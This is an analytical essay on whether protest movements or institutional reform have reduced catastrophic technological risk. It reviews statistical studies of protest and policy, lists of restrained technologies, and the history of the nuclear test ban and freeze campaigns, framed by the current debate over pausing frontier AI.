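# Do radical movements or institutional reform have a track record in reducing catastrophic technological risk?

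## What would count as a track record

People have tried to limit dangerous technologies through campaigns and through institutions. Campaigners have marched against nuclear weapons, blocked reactor sites, boycotted genetically modified (GM) food and refused to build surveillance tools. Scientists, regulators and diplomats have written research guidelines, issued licences and negotiated treaties. People now cite both histories in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Protest groups such as PauseAI want developers to pause building more powerful systems, while sceptics of protest would rather work through regulators and treaties. Both camps can name victories, but it is harder to tell how many of those victories made a catastrophe less likely, and people disagree about this partly because they measure different things.

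### The terms

A radical movement is an organised campaign to end or deeply restrict a technology, or one that uses disruptive tactics such as blockades. Institutional reform is change through established bodies (professional associations, regulators, legislatures, courts, treaty conferences), usually in steps. Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology causes mass death or lasting damage on a national or global scale. Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that somebody could have pursued, though it can be hard to establish that anybody could have.

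The definition of a radical movement covers radical demands or radical tactics, and a movement can easily have one without the other. The American Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. That was a radical demand to make of a superpower, yet the campaign is best known for petitions and state referendums, which are conventional tactics. If the same people had blockaded a warhead factory to demand better security for the warheads, their tactics would have been radical, but any defence ministry could have granted the demand. So evidence that blockades lose public support is not evidence against ambitious demands.

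Movements are harder to separate from institutional reform. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) count lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement activity alongside marches and civil disobedience, provided that the organisation mobilises ordinary citizens who lack political power. They also point out that key political decisions are made by executives, legislators, administrators and judges, whom no movement directly controls. A movement that wins a ban has therefore nearly always won it through an institution. Most cases in one track record also belong in the other, which leaves open how much movements and institutions each contributed.

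### From campaign to risk

A campaign or reform effort counts as a success only if it leads someone with authority to make a decision, that decision changes what people build or use, and the change lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

The chain can break at any point, as in the case of research on stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2021 a Harvard project called SCoPEx planned a trial balloon flight in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. Swedish environmental organisations and the Saami Council, an Indigenous body, published a letter demanding that the project stop, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Charlie Harrison (*Efficacy of AI Activism*, 2023) judges from the timing that the letter was probably the main reason.

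The third link held only in part. Universities observed a moratorium that no law required, but a start-up called Make Sunsets released sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and an independent researcher ran secret flights in Britain. The quantities were tiny, less than ten grams a flight for the start-up.

There is very little evidence for the fourth link. A balloon that carries no particles cannot wreck the climate, so stopping the research could reduce risk only by preventing a later deployment that it would have made possible. Losing the research could also raise the risk, if a government one day sprays in a hurry without knowing what the particles do.

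Most research on movements stops at the second link. Amenta and colleagues divide law-making into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and implementing it. They report that protest has most influence on the agenda, and they urge scholars to study the later stages. They warn that a movement can achieve its stated goals with negligible consequences, or miss them and still have considerable impact. In *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action*, Gulliver, Star and colleagues started from 640 studies and found 113 that examined outcomes over time. Those 113 reported 59 distinct kinds of outcome, with no consistent standard of evidence for causal claims.

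Studies that stop early do so because historians can look up when a decision was made and who signed it, but they can't look up the probability of a nuclear war in 1987, let alone what it would have been without the peace movement. The fourth link requires an estimate of risk from someone who understands the technology, and scholars of protest rarely have one.

### Attributing a reduction in risk

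The whole chain fits into one formula:

attributable risk reduction = (probability of restraint with the campaign − probability without it) × (risk without restraint − risk with restraint) − harms caused by the restraint

The first bracket is the campaign's counterfactual effect on the decision, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. The second is the value of the restraint if it comes about. Everything has to be in the same unit, such as expected deaths. The harms need the same discount as the benefits, because a campaign that raises the chance of a ban by two percentage points is responsible for only two per cent of the ban's harm. The formula applies equally to reforms.

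In a hypothetical example, two campaigns each oppose a technology that could cause a catastrophe killing 100 million people. Campaign A is influential and opposes a technology that is unlikely to cause the catastrophe, while Campaign B has little influence and opposes one that is much more likely to.

| Invented figures | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of restraint with the campaign | 70% | 12% |
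| Probability of restraint without it | 30% | 10% |
| Difference | 40 points | 2 points |
| Chance of catastrophe without restraint | 0.002% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe with restraint | 0.001% | 1% |
| Expected deaths that restraint would avert | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share attributable to the campaign | 400 | 20,000 |
| Deaths that restraint would cause | 3,000 | 200,000 |
| Share attributable to the campaign | 1,200 | 4,000 |
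| Net expected deaths averted | −800 | 16,000 |

Campaign A will usually end in a ban. Campaign B loses 88 times in 100, and when it wins, the ban would probably have come anyway. Scoring the two by their victories would put A far ahead, even though B saves thousands of lives in expectation and A causes some deaths. More influence cannot turn a bad restraint into a good one, because the first bracket multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so if A's organisers doubled their influence, they would double the damage.

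The harms of forgoing a technology can be very large. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that countries that turned away from nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year as a result. It also estimates that forgoing vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, gave up the chance to save 100,000 to a million lives from COVID-19 alone. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but harms of that size could far outweigh a modest reduction in risk.

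The second bracket can also be zero or negative. If a ban in one country moves the work to another (displacement), global risk may not change, and it rises if the new developers are less careful.

In the formal model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), development is irreversible, and people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint today delays the technology's benefits but preserves the option of halting later if it turns out to be too dangerous. On that view, even a pause that ends in full adoption may have been worthwhile, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss its value.

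### Estimates of protest influence

Few numbers are available for the first bracket. Harrison gives estimates for six case studies in an essay he wrote during a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance. Each estimate is a range, in percentage points, for how much protest raised the probability of the event. He counts open letters and other public advocacy as protest.

| Case | Event | Estimate |
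|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| | Cancellation of SPICE, another planned experiment | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up its arsenal, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| | Sweden abandons its weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| | Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze", 1980s | 20–40 |
| | The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Climate | Specific UK emissions reductions, 2019 | 40–70 |
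| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| CFCs (ozone-destroying chemicals) | Domestic bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| GM crops | Europe's de facto moratorium, late 1990s | 30–50 |

Harrison acknowledges that he spent only about two to five hours reading about most cases, though he also wrote a longer study of the GM protests. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. His own account contains rival explanations for the outcomes. The principal scientist of SPICE blamed its cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent, and in Kazakhstan the United States was paying for the removal of the weapons and supplying technical help.

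The metric was also flawed. Harrison first defined influence as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have occurred without protests. Jobst Heitzig, commenting a few days after publication, objected that this assumes the protests made the restraint certain just because it occurred. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of banning a crop if nobody protests and a 70% chance if people do. If people protest and the ban goes through, Harrison's first metric credits them with 40 percentage points, although they added only 10. Heitzig therefore thought the published numbers overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount. Harrison accepted the point and redefined the metric as the difference between the two probabilities, which is the formula's first bracket. The new definition does not give the ranges a firmer basis, and they are best read as one informed person's guesses.

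These figures are guesses, but the highest are for one country's emissions cuts, a research balloon and crop approvals. The estimates for the nuclear weapons cases, which are Kazakhstan, Sweden and the arms treaties, all have a maximum of 15 points. Harrison was asking about influence and left aside whether each restraint was wise, so his table has nothing for the second bracket. Including that bracket could easily reverse the order, because five points on a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely may be worth more than fifty on a moratorium on new crops.

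### Which cases get counted

Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, and that affects what his set can show. The same problem applies on a larger scale to a longlist compiled by Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It contains about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after development. Maas subjectively rated how strong each restraint was and how well it would transfer to artificial general intelligence, and said that many cases needed much more investigation. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), mentions radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

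The list is good evidence that restraint happens, including with weapons that military planners wanted. But Maas assembled it by searching for restraint, so it cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed. A list of 160 successes could come from 200 attempts or from 20,000. The list also cannot show what caused the successes. Even if most of them followed a public scandal, we would need to know whether scandals were rarer among the technologies that went ahead, which the list leaves out.

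Movement research has a milder version of the problem. Gulliver and colleagues found 37 studies that claimed only success, 44 that claimed a mixture of success and failure, and three that examined failed action. By contrast, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a preprint that pools two decades of journal articles, reports that the most common finding is no influence on policy from either. New collections have the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* covered the launch of the AI Resist List, a public database of acts of resistance to the AI industry from around the world. The list is useful to organisers, but it can't be used to work out a success rate. One remedy is to sample first and look at outcomes afterwards, as the sociologist William Gamson did with a random sample of American movement organisations. Nobody seems to have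 done the equivalent for dangerous technologies, and it is hard to define the population to sample from.

Maas thinks the historical record is also biased in the other direction. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, while a weapon that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. He therefore suspects that 160 is an undercount. He may well be right, but the success rate would still be unknown, because failed attempts at restraint are also forgotten.

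We also need to decide what "could have pursued" means. When a state gives up a promising weapon, observers tend to conclude afterwards that it would never have worked, since otherwise the state would have raced for it. Maas warns against this, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an abandoned technology was viable. His examples include the early electric car, which he says lost out because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, is harder to judge. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it, and the US Senate cut its funding in 1971, but by then its costs were climbing fast and its engineers faced problems they might never have solved.

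AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if some actor could have expected substantial value from the technology and passed it up because of downsides that would have fallen on others. This definition is meant to exclude technologies that were merely bad investments, and it does so as long as someone can estimate the value credibly.

The most convincing evidence that a technology was viable is that someone else adopted it. Harrison cites about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year in Europe against more than 70 million in the United States, which shows that Europe turned down a technology that worked. But it also shows that the restraint did not extend to the United States. When a risk is global, restraint is often easiest to prove where it did least to reduce the danger. If every country held back, it is hardest to show that the technology was viable.

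## What statistical studies of protest and policy find

Harrison judged the influence of protest one case at a time. In statistical studies, researchers count a movement's protests in each year over decades and check whether policy changed afterwards, so the data include years when people protested and policy did not change.

Marco Giugni's *Useless Protest?* (2007) applies this approach to three American movements between 1975 and 1995. The ecology movement campaigned on environmental problems such as toxic waste, the antinuclear movement opposed nuclear power stations, and the peace movement opposed the arms race and military interventions. Giugni, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, suspected from the start that protesters might have no effect, because they are minorities with little power.

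### Three models of influence

Giugni compares three models. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy on its own. In the indirect-effect model, protesters first win over politicians or the public, who then bring about the change. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when it coincides with support from elite allies, favourable public opinion or both.

The indirect model implies that organisers can win allies by protesting. Under the joint model, a march achieves nothing when Congress is hostile and the public is indifferent, and organisers may have no way to change either.

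Giugni expected the joint model to fit best. He also expected the peace movement to have the hardest task, because other states limit the concessions a government can make in foreign policy, and because defence is a core interest of the state, with a great deal of money and power at stake. He expected the ecology movement to have the easiest task, since it mostly raises domestic issues on which people broadly agree. He placed the antinuclear movement in between, because nuclear power is a domestic issue but the authorities have a lot to lose on it.

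### What Giugni found

Giugni counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* for all 21 years. He included demonstrations, blockades, occupations and violent actions, but left out lawsuits and public statements because his sample would have missed most of them. He counted about nine ecology protests, eight antinuclear protests and fifteen peace protests in an average year. The annual antinuclear count ranged from none to 73, peaking around the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

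He measured environmental policy by the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) share of federal spending and the environment's share of state spending. For nuclear power he used its share of US electricity and the number of construction permits, and for peace he used defence's share of federal spending. He measured elite allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and the number of supportive statements from political elites in the newspaper. For public opinion he used polls on whether the government spent too little on the environment or too much on defence, and whether it should allow more nuclear plants.

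Each regression tests whether a factor in one year predicts the percentage change in a policy measure in the next. Giugni multiplied the factors together for the joint model. The coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that when the factor is one standard deviation above its average, the policy change tends to be half a standard deviation above its average.

| Factor in one year | Ecology: EPA's share of spending | Antinuclear: nuclear share of electricity | Peace: defence share of spending |
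|---|---|---|---|
| *Direction the movement wanted* | *up* | *down* | *down* |
| Protest alone | 0.02 | −0.31 | 0.45* |
| Protest × Democratic seats | 0.04 | −0.32 | 0.45* |
| Protest × elite statements | 0.48** | −0.29 | 0.32 |
| Protest × public opinion | 0.17 | −0.49* | 0.35 |
| Protest × seats × opinion | 0.22 | −0.49* | 0.35 |
| Protest × statements × opinion | 0.66*** | −0.44* | 0.29 |

Significant at the \*10%, \*\*5% or \*\*\*1% level.

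Protest alone did not predict any change that a movement wanted. The only statistically significant result was that defence spending tended to grow faster after years with many peace protests, the opposite of what the protesters sought.

The indirect model failed because no movement completed both steps. Politicians made more pro-peace statements after years of heavy peace protest (0.45), but those statements did not predict defence spending (0.09). Environmental spending grew faster when Democrats held more seats (0.44 for the EPA, 0.47 for the states), but ecology protests did not lead politicians to make more pro-ecology statements (0.11). None of the three movements measurably shifted public opinion.

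Protest was associated with policy change only in the joint model, which considers protest together with political allies and public opinion. Ecology protest was associated with faster growth in the EPA's budget when politicians were also speaking up for the environment, and the association was stronger when public opinion was favourable too. Antinuclear protest combined with public opposition was associated with slower growth in nuclear power's share of electricity, though no combination had a significant effect on construction permits. Peace movement protest showed no effect on policy in any of the models.

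Giugni's prediction about difficulty was therefore partly right. The peace movement did worst, as he expected, but he found little difference between ecology and antinuclear protest. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), Amenta and colleagues also found that military matters were among the hardest to affect, although 50 of the 54 movements they reviewed had some positive influence on policy. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that protest works, but it acknowledges that many of the studies looked at large movements, which were more likely to succeed.

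The joint effects are also weaker evidence than their reported significance levels suggest. Giugni had only 16 to 20 yearly observations for each regression, and he filled gaps in the polls by interpolation. He ran 25 regressions for the joint model and accepted anything significant at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce two or three significant results. He found six, one of them in the wrong direction.

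In these regressions, Giugni multiplied the factors together but left out the separate factors, which he acknowledges can bias the results. On their own, elite statements had a coefficient of 0.37 on the EPA's budget, public opinion 0.34, and protest 0.02. The product of all three could therefore predict the budget mainly because of elite statements and public opinion, with protest adding very little.

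### The same data with another method

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, checked the conclusions on data from Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), which covers Italy and Switzerland as well as the United States. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which involves recording whether each condition (here strong protest, favourable opinion and allies in parliament) was present or absent in each case, then using logic to find the simplest combinations of conditions that always came with policy change.

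Their 30 cases are periods of unusually strong or unusually weak protest. They conclude that protest alone was never enough to change policy, and that protest mattered most for the environment, which agrees with the earlier analysis. But the joint model, which fitted the United States best and Italy worst in the earlier analysis, now fitted Italy best, perhaps because they had found Italian polling data that Giugni lacked.

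A simple count of their cases is less kind to protest:

| Movement | Policy changed after strong protest | Policy changed after weak protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| All | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Overall, policy changed about as often after periods of little protest as after periods of frequent protest. Ecology protest looks effective, but military policy mostly changed when there was little peace protest.

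The finding that protest alone was never enough also depends on the threshold Giugni and Yamasaki set for favourable public opinion. When they compared movements, they required 63% support for more environmental spending. Switzerland in 1985–86 (54%) and the United States in 1987–90 (58%) fell below that threshold and lacked strong allies in parliament, yet environmental policy changed in both, so protest counted as succeeding alone. When they compared countries, they lowered the threshold to 53% for Switzerland and 48% for the United States, and the same two cases counted as protest and favourable opinion working together. The lower thresholds are easier to defend, since 54% and 58% are both majorities, but a conclusion that depends on how two cases are classified isn't very secure.

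Protest against nuclear reactors in Switzerland had faded by 1988, but in 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on nuclear power. Giugni and Yamasaki count this as a change without a strong movement. But protesters had been fighting one planned reactor since 1975, and the dispute had gradually moved into parliament and referendums. If those early protests helped make the 1990 vote possible, a method that covers only the few years before a policy change would miss their effect.

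### Agnone's more favourable result

Jon Agnone, a sociologist at the University of Washington, analyzed 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. According to the university, he found that protest did more to get such bills passed than institutional tactics such as lobbying, petitions and court cases, and that each protest in a given year raised the number of bills passed by about 2.2%.

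Agnone's published version, *Amplifying Public Opinion* (2007), extends the period to 1998 and finds a smaller increase in laws, 1.2% per protest. At that rate, twenty extra protests in a year would bring roughly a quarter more laws. He still found that inside advocacy had limited impact, and that protest and public opinion achieved more together than either did alone. Election timing and party control mattered much more, at least in the early version, where a bill was over 200% more likely to pass in a congressional election year and 75% more likely when Democrats controlled both houses.

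Agnone and Giugni disagree less than their main findings suggest. Both found that protest works best in combination with something else, and both found little effect from inside advocacy, which Giugni measured by the campaign money that sympathetic political action committees spent. There are at least two possible reasons why Agnone found that protest has an effect by itself and Giugni didn't.

Agnone counted laws, while Giugni measured spending because some laws transform a policy area and others are cosmetic. Congress can pass a law in response to protest without giving the EPA more money to enforce it. The studies also cover different periods. Agnone's data include the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the modern environmental movement grew rapidly and the EPA began work. Giugni's data start in 1975, after much of that growth had happened. Protest may well have more effect on a government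 that has no environmental policy than on the yearly budget of an existing agency.

Agnone's claim about lobbying is harder to accept. Newspapers report a sit-in more readily than a meeting in a senator's office, so researchers who rely on them can easily underestimate inside work. *Where does our power originate*, an activist's article in Grist, nevertheless used his results to argue that a round of climate rallies with a $100,000 budget would improve the odds of federal action by 1.2% to 10%. By the same reasoning, more than $150 million a year of communications and advocacy would have no measurable influence. This reasoning assumes that each protest causes the extra legislation and that inside work the study failed to detect had no effect.

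Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006), in *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, give inside advocacy a larger role. They studied congressional hearings as well as laws between 1961 and 1990, and found that the environmental movement directly increased the number of hearings but had no direct effect on the passage of laws. Laws were more likely to pass when Congress was already paying attention to the environment, and when protest and inside advocacy were both at high levels. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether protest or inside advocacy is more effective, because each depends on the other.

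### Separating protest from its causes

All of these studies face the problem that the same events can cause both protest and policy. An oil spill leads people to protest and also makes legislators want to act. If a law follows, it will look like an effect of the protest in a regression, even if Congress would have passed it anyway.

The bias can also run the other way, and probably did for the peace movement. The Reagan administration's military build-up raised defence spending for several years and provoked the protests of the early 1980s, including the nuclear freeze campaign. In a regression, peace protest is then associated with higher defence spending, even though the protests clearly didn't cause the build-up. Measuring policy a year after the protests doesn't solve this, because the build-up was still going on. Giugni argues that controls would probably have weakened his results further.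 That is reasonable for the ecology movement, but for the peace movement, controlling for the build-up could just as well have revealed an effect.

Economists have used rain to partly separate the effect of rallies from the effect of the political views behind them. Rain on the day of a rally keeps some people at home, and political views don't affect the weather. Researchers can therefore compare places where it rained that day with places that were about equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. If politics later develops differently in the dry places, their larger rallies are the likely reason.

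In 2013, Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the effects of protests by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns. The Climate Emergency Fund reports that larger protests in a county increased the number of Tea Party supporters there by 45% and opposition to higher taxes on the wealthy by 25%. Members of Congress whose districts had larger protests also voted more conservatively in 2009 and 2010.

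This is much better evidence that protest can cause political change than a correlation between yearly totals. But the method relies on comparing places where it rained with places where it didn't, so it can't be used to test whether protest produced a treaty or a national ban, which applies to both. The Tea Party may also not be a typical movement, and it had many sympathisers among Republican politicians, so its success is compatible with the joint model.

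Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to the environment. They compared opinion, votes and legislation before and after each wave began, and between places with more and less protest. The protests produced a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on these outcomes. The exception was the Black Lives Matter wave after the death of George Floyd, which increased support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons suggest that transgressive protest has more impact than contained demonstrations. Their evidence for this comes largely from one wave out of 14, and experiments on radical groups test the idea more directly.

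### Why spending and laws are poor measures of risk

Even a perfect estimate of protest's effect on budgets and laws would leave out most of what matters for catastrophic risk. A government can make nuclear war less likely without spending less on defence. Better locks on warheads and more reliable warning systems cost money, so if a peace movement won them, Giugni's measure would record a small failure. If a government stopped building warheads and spent the savings on tanks, the measure would show no change.

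A lower nuclear share of electricity counts as a success for the anti-nuclear movement, even if coal plants replace the lost power and kill more people through air pollution. Neither that share nor the number of permits shows whether existing reactors became safer, although many protesters feared an accident at one of them. Counting environmental laws has a similar weakness, because a law that prevents a disaster counts the same as a trivial one.

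Giugni also points out that a movement can succeed by keeping policy unchanged. If it prevents a large increase in defence spending, the budget stays flat and his regressions show no effect. This matters a great deal for dangerous technologies, because their opponents often want to stop them before they exist.

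## Mass protest and nuclear weapons

Giugni found that peace protest did not measurably reduce defence's share of US federal spending. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf tested a different outcome, whether US governments chose to enter talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) reports that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of those choices. Both results can be right, because a president can open talks without giving anything up, while a cut in the defence budget takes money from the armed services and their suppliers. But talks that can be opened without concessions may also change very little, so it matters what they achieved.

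The historian Lawrence Wittner (2013) makes a much larger claim in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, crediting a worldwide mass movement with curbing the arms race and preventing nuclear war. Wittner is also an activist, and was co-chair of the national board of the disarmament group Peace Action when Waging Nonviolence, a news site about protest movements, interviewed him. But according to *Peace through Protest?* (Bone, 2014), a review of one of his books, he had assumed that the campaigns were ineffectual until he read the government records. His case rests largely on what officials wrote and said about the protesters.

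### How protest could change a decision

Protest can make a policy politically harder to sustain, for instance by making Congress less willing to fund it. It can also give officials who already favour restraint an argument to use against their colleagues, and make allied governments reluctant to accept weapons on their territory. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, adds that campaigners can supply information and policy ideas, and speculates that they lead politicians to spend more time learning what a nuclear war would do.

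Knopf concludes from his case studies that protest can put arms control on the agenda and sometimes determine the subject of the talks. He finds that protesters have little influence on the terms once serious negotiations begin, though they can help again when a treaty needs the Senate's approval. Because the terms determine how much a treaty restrains anyone, this conclusion is unflattering to the nuclear freeze movement, even though Knopf took part in it as a student.

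### Fallout and the test ban

At the end of February 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected eight megatons and got fifteen, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Life-threatening fallout covered some 5,000 square miles. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified US documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

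President Eisenhower worried about public opinion almost immediately. In May 1954 he complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing, and he did not overrule them for four years.

Meanwhile, activists in the United States founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), and marches by Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament drew up to 150,000 people. According to Wittner, Eisenhower said in 1957 that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". In March 1958 he admitted privately that world opinion was more powerful than the new weapons in obliging the country to follow certain policies. A month later his secretary of state, John Foster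 Dulles, warned that refusing arms control could lose the country major allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain.

These remarks are good evidence that public opinion made testing politically harder at home and among allies. The two men were speaking at the time, mostly in private, and neither welcomed the pressure.

Public opinion was only part of what stopped the tests. Eisenhower changed course in 1958, after his new science advisers gave him reasons to think that a ban would benefit the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all classes of weapon by the end of the year, and that monitors could detect most cheating. Then, at the end of March, the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests. That summer, experts from both sides agreed in Geneva on a design for a monitoring network.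 The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and a moratorium began that autumn.

David Patterson, a former editor-in-chief of the US government's published diplomatic records, responded to Wittner at an event on Wittner's book. According to the Wilson Center's summary, *Confronting the Bomb*, Patterson broadly accepted Wittner's thesis but considered the movement only one of several important influences on mostly pragmatic leaders. The events of 1958 support his view. Eisenhower had known since 1954 that testing was unpopular, and he acted once he also had scientific allies, a Soviet offer to answer and some prospect of verification. This fits Giugni's joint model, in which protest needs support from inside government.

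The movement's effect is also hard to separate from that of the alarm that produced it. Neither SANE nor the British campaign existed when Eisenhower made his "skunks" complaint, and many people would have feared fallout without them. Campaigners kept the subject in public view and gave people something to demand, but nobody has measured how much of the "world opinion" in these documents they created.

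The moratorium lasted just under three years. Nikita Khrushchev, under pressure from the Soviet military and during a crisis over Berlin, resumed testing in September 1961. President Kennedy began underground tests within weeks but delayed atmospheric tests until the following April, partly because his secretary of state feared the political reaction. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

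Kennedy had his own reasons to want a treaty. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop or isolate China's programme. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also made both sides more interested in a treaty. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the conciliatory speech with which Kennedy reopened the negotiations in June 1963. American, British and Soviet representatives signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling most of the credit for pushing the president towards the treaty.

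### What the test ban left out

The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The campaigners had wanted to end all testing. The terms were much closer to a proposal John McCone, the AEC's chairman, had made in January 1959. McCone, who had opposed the moratorium, wanted to ban atmospheric tests but let underground ones continue until the two sides had agreed on how to verify a ban. Dulles told him this was politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for the failure of the talks.

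By 1963, the American and Soviet governments had failed to agree on inspections. American officials wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which might be earthquakes or secret explosions. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six visits a year, and Khrushchev would accept two or three at most. The dispute resulted partly from a mistake. Soon after the talks began, US officials announced that small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light, and protest marches could not have corrected it.

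Protest mattered again in the Senate, because years of campaigning had helped to make the treaty popular. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also dropped their opposition after the government met their conditions on further testing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The episode closely matches Knopf's account. Protest helped to make testing the subject of the talks and helped the treaty through the Senate, but the terms came out of an argument among officials and scientists.

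The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to sign. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. Those 73 tests were spread over about sixteen years, whereas the signatories had carried out 231 in six years. Some American and Soviet underground tests after 1963 also vented radioactive gases and particles across national borders (National Security Archive, 2013).

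Even so, the treaty benefited public health. According to the National Security Archive, a study by two US health agencies tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Pauling estimated that a million people worldwide would die if testing continued. He was campaigning against the tests at the time, so his figure calls for caution, but even a small fraction of it would be a large number of lives.

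The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, and may have helped to protect it. David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963. He argues that politicians use arms control to manage opposition at home as well as relations abroad. Protest fades once the authorities appear to be handling a problem, whether or not they have solved it, so a concession can weaken the movement that won it.

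The protest movement declined after the 1963 test ban treaty, partly because many activists believed that the treaty had ended the worst of the danger. Others were exhausted, and the Vietnam War soon drew many of them away. The war would probably have done so without any treaty, so the treaty does not explain the whole decline. But fallout had frightened people who found nuclear war too abstract to worry about, and once the tests moved underground, weapons designers could continue their work without reminding the public of it.

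Meyer counts the treaty among several modest wins that made the world a little less dangerous, and he thinks it is a mistake to judge movements by whether they achieved what their slogans demanded. The US government had also created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, partly in response to political pressure. The agency employed people to work on arms control when few others were thinking about it.

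### The freeze and the missiles in Europe

In December 1979, NATO governments decided to place American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles, while also offering talks. Large protests followed in the countries due to host the American missiles. In the United States, campaigners backed the defence analyst Randall Forsberg's proposal for a nuclear freeze by both superpowers.

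On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, then the largest demonstration in American history. That autumn voters backed the nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by a substantial majority in 1983, but Republicans blocked it in the Senate. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform.

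No US government ever adopted the freeze, but Knopf finds that pressure from the movement led the Reagan administration to begin strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union earlier than it had planned. Officials had meant to wait until they had finished a large programme of modernisation. The movement also had some influence through the budget, because sympathetic legislators controlled funding that Reagan needed. He wanted 200 new MX missiles, and Congress eventually paid for 50. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, gave an unusually specific account of how the movement affected policy. He told Wittner that winning the money required political support, which in turn required "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

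The "zero option" had more to do with Europe. Reagan proposed it on 18 November 1981, seven months before the New York march, offering to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. The State Department had wanted talks to satisfy the European allies. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who disliked arms control, then persuaded the government to open with a demand that seemed impossible to meet. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes several officials who say that the proposal's designers expected and wanted a refusal, so that deployment could go ahead. One of these officials, Thomas Graham, called it "a formula for stalemate". On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt of the State Department told the peace activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners.

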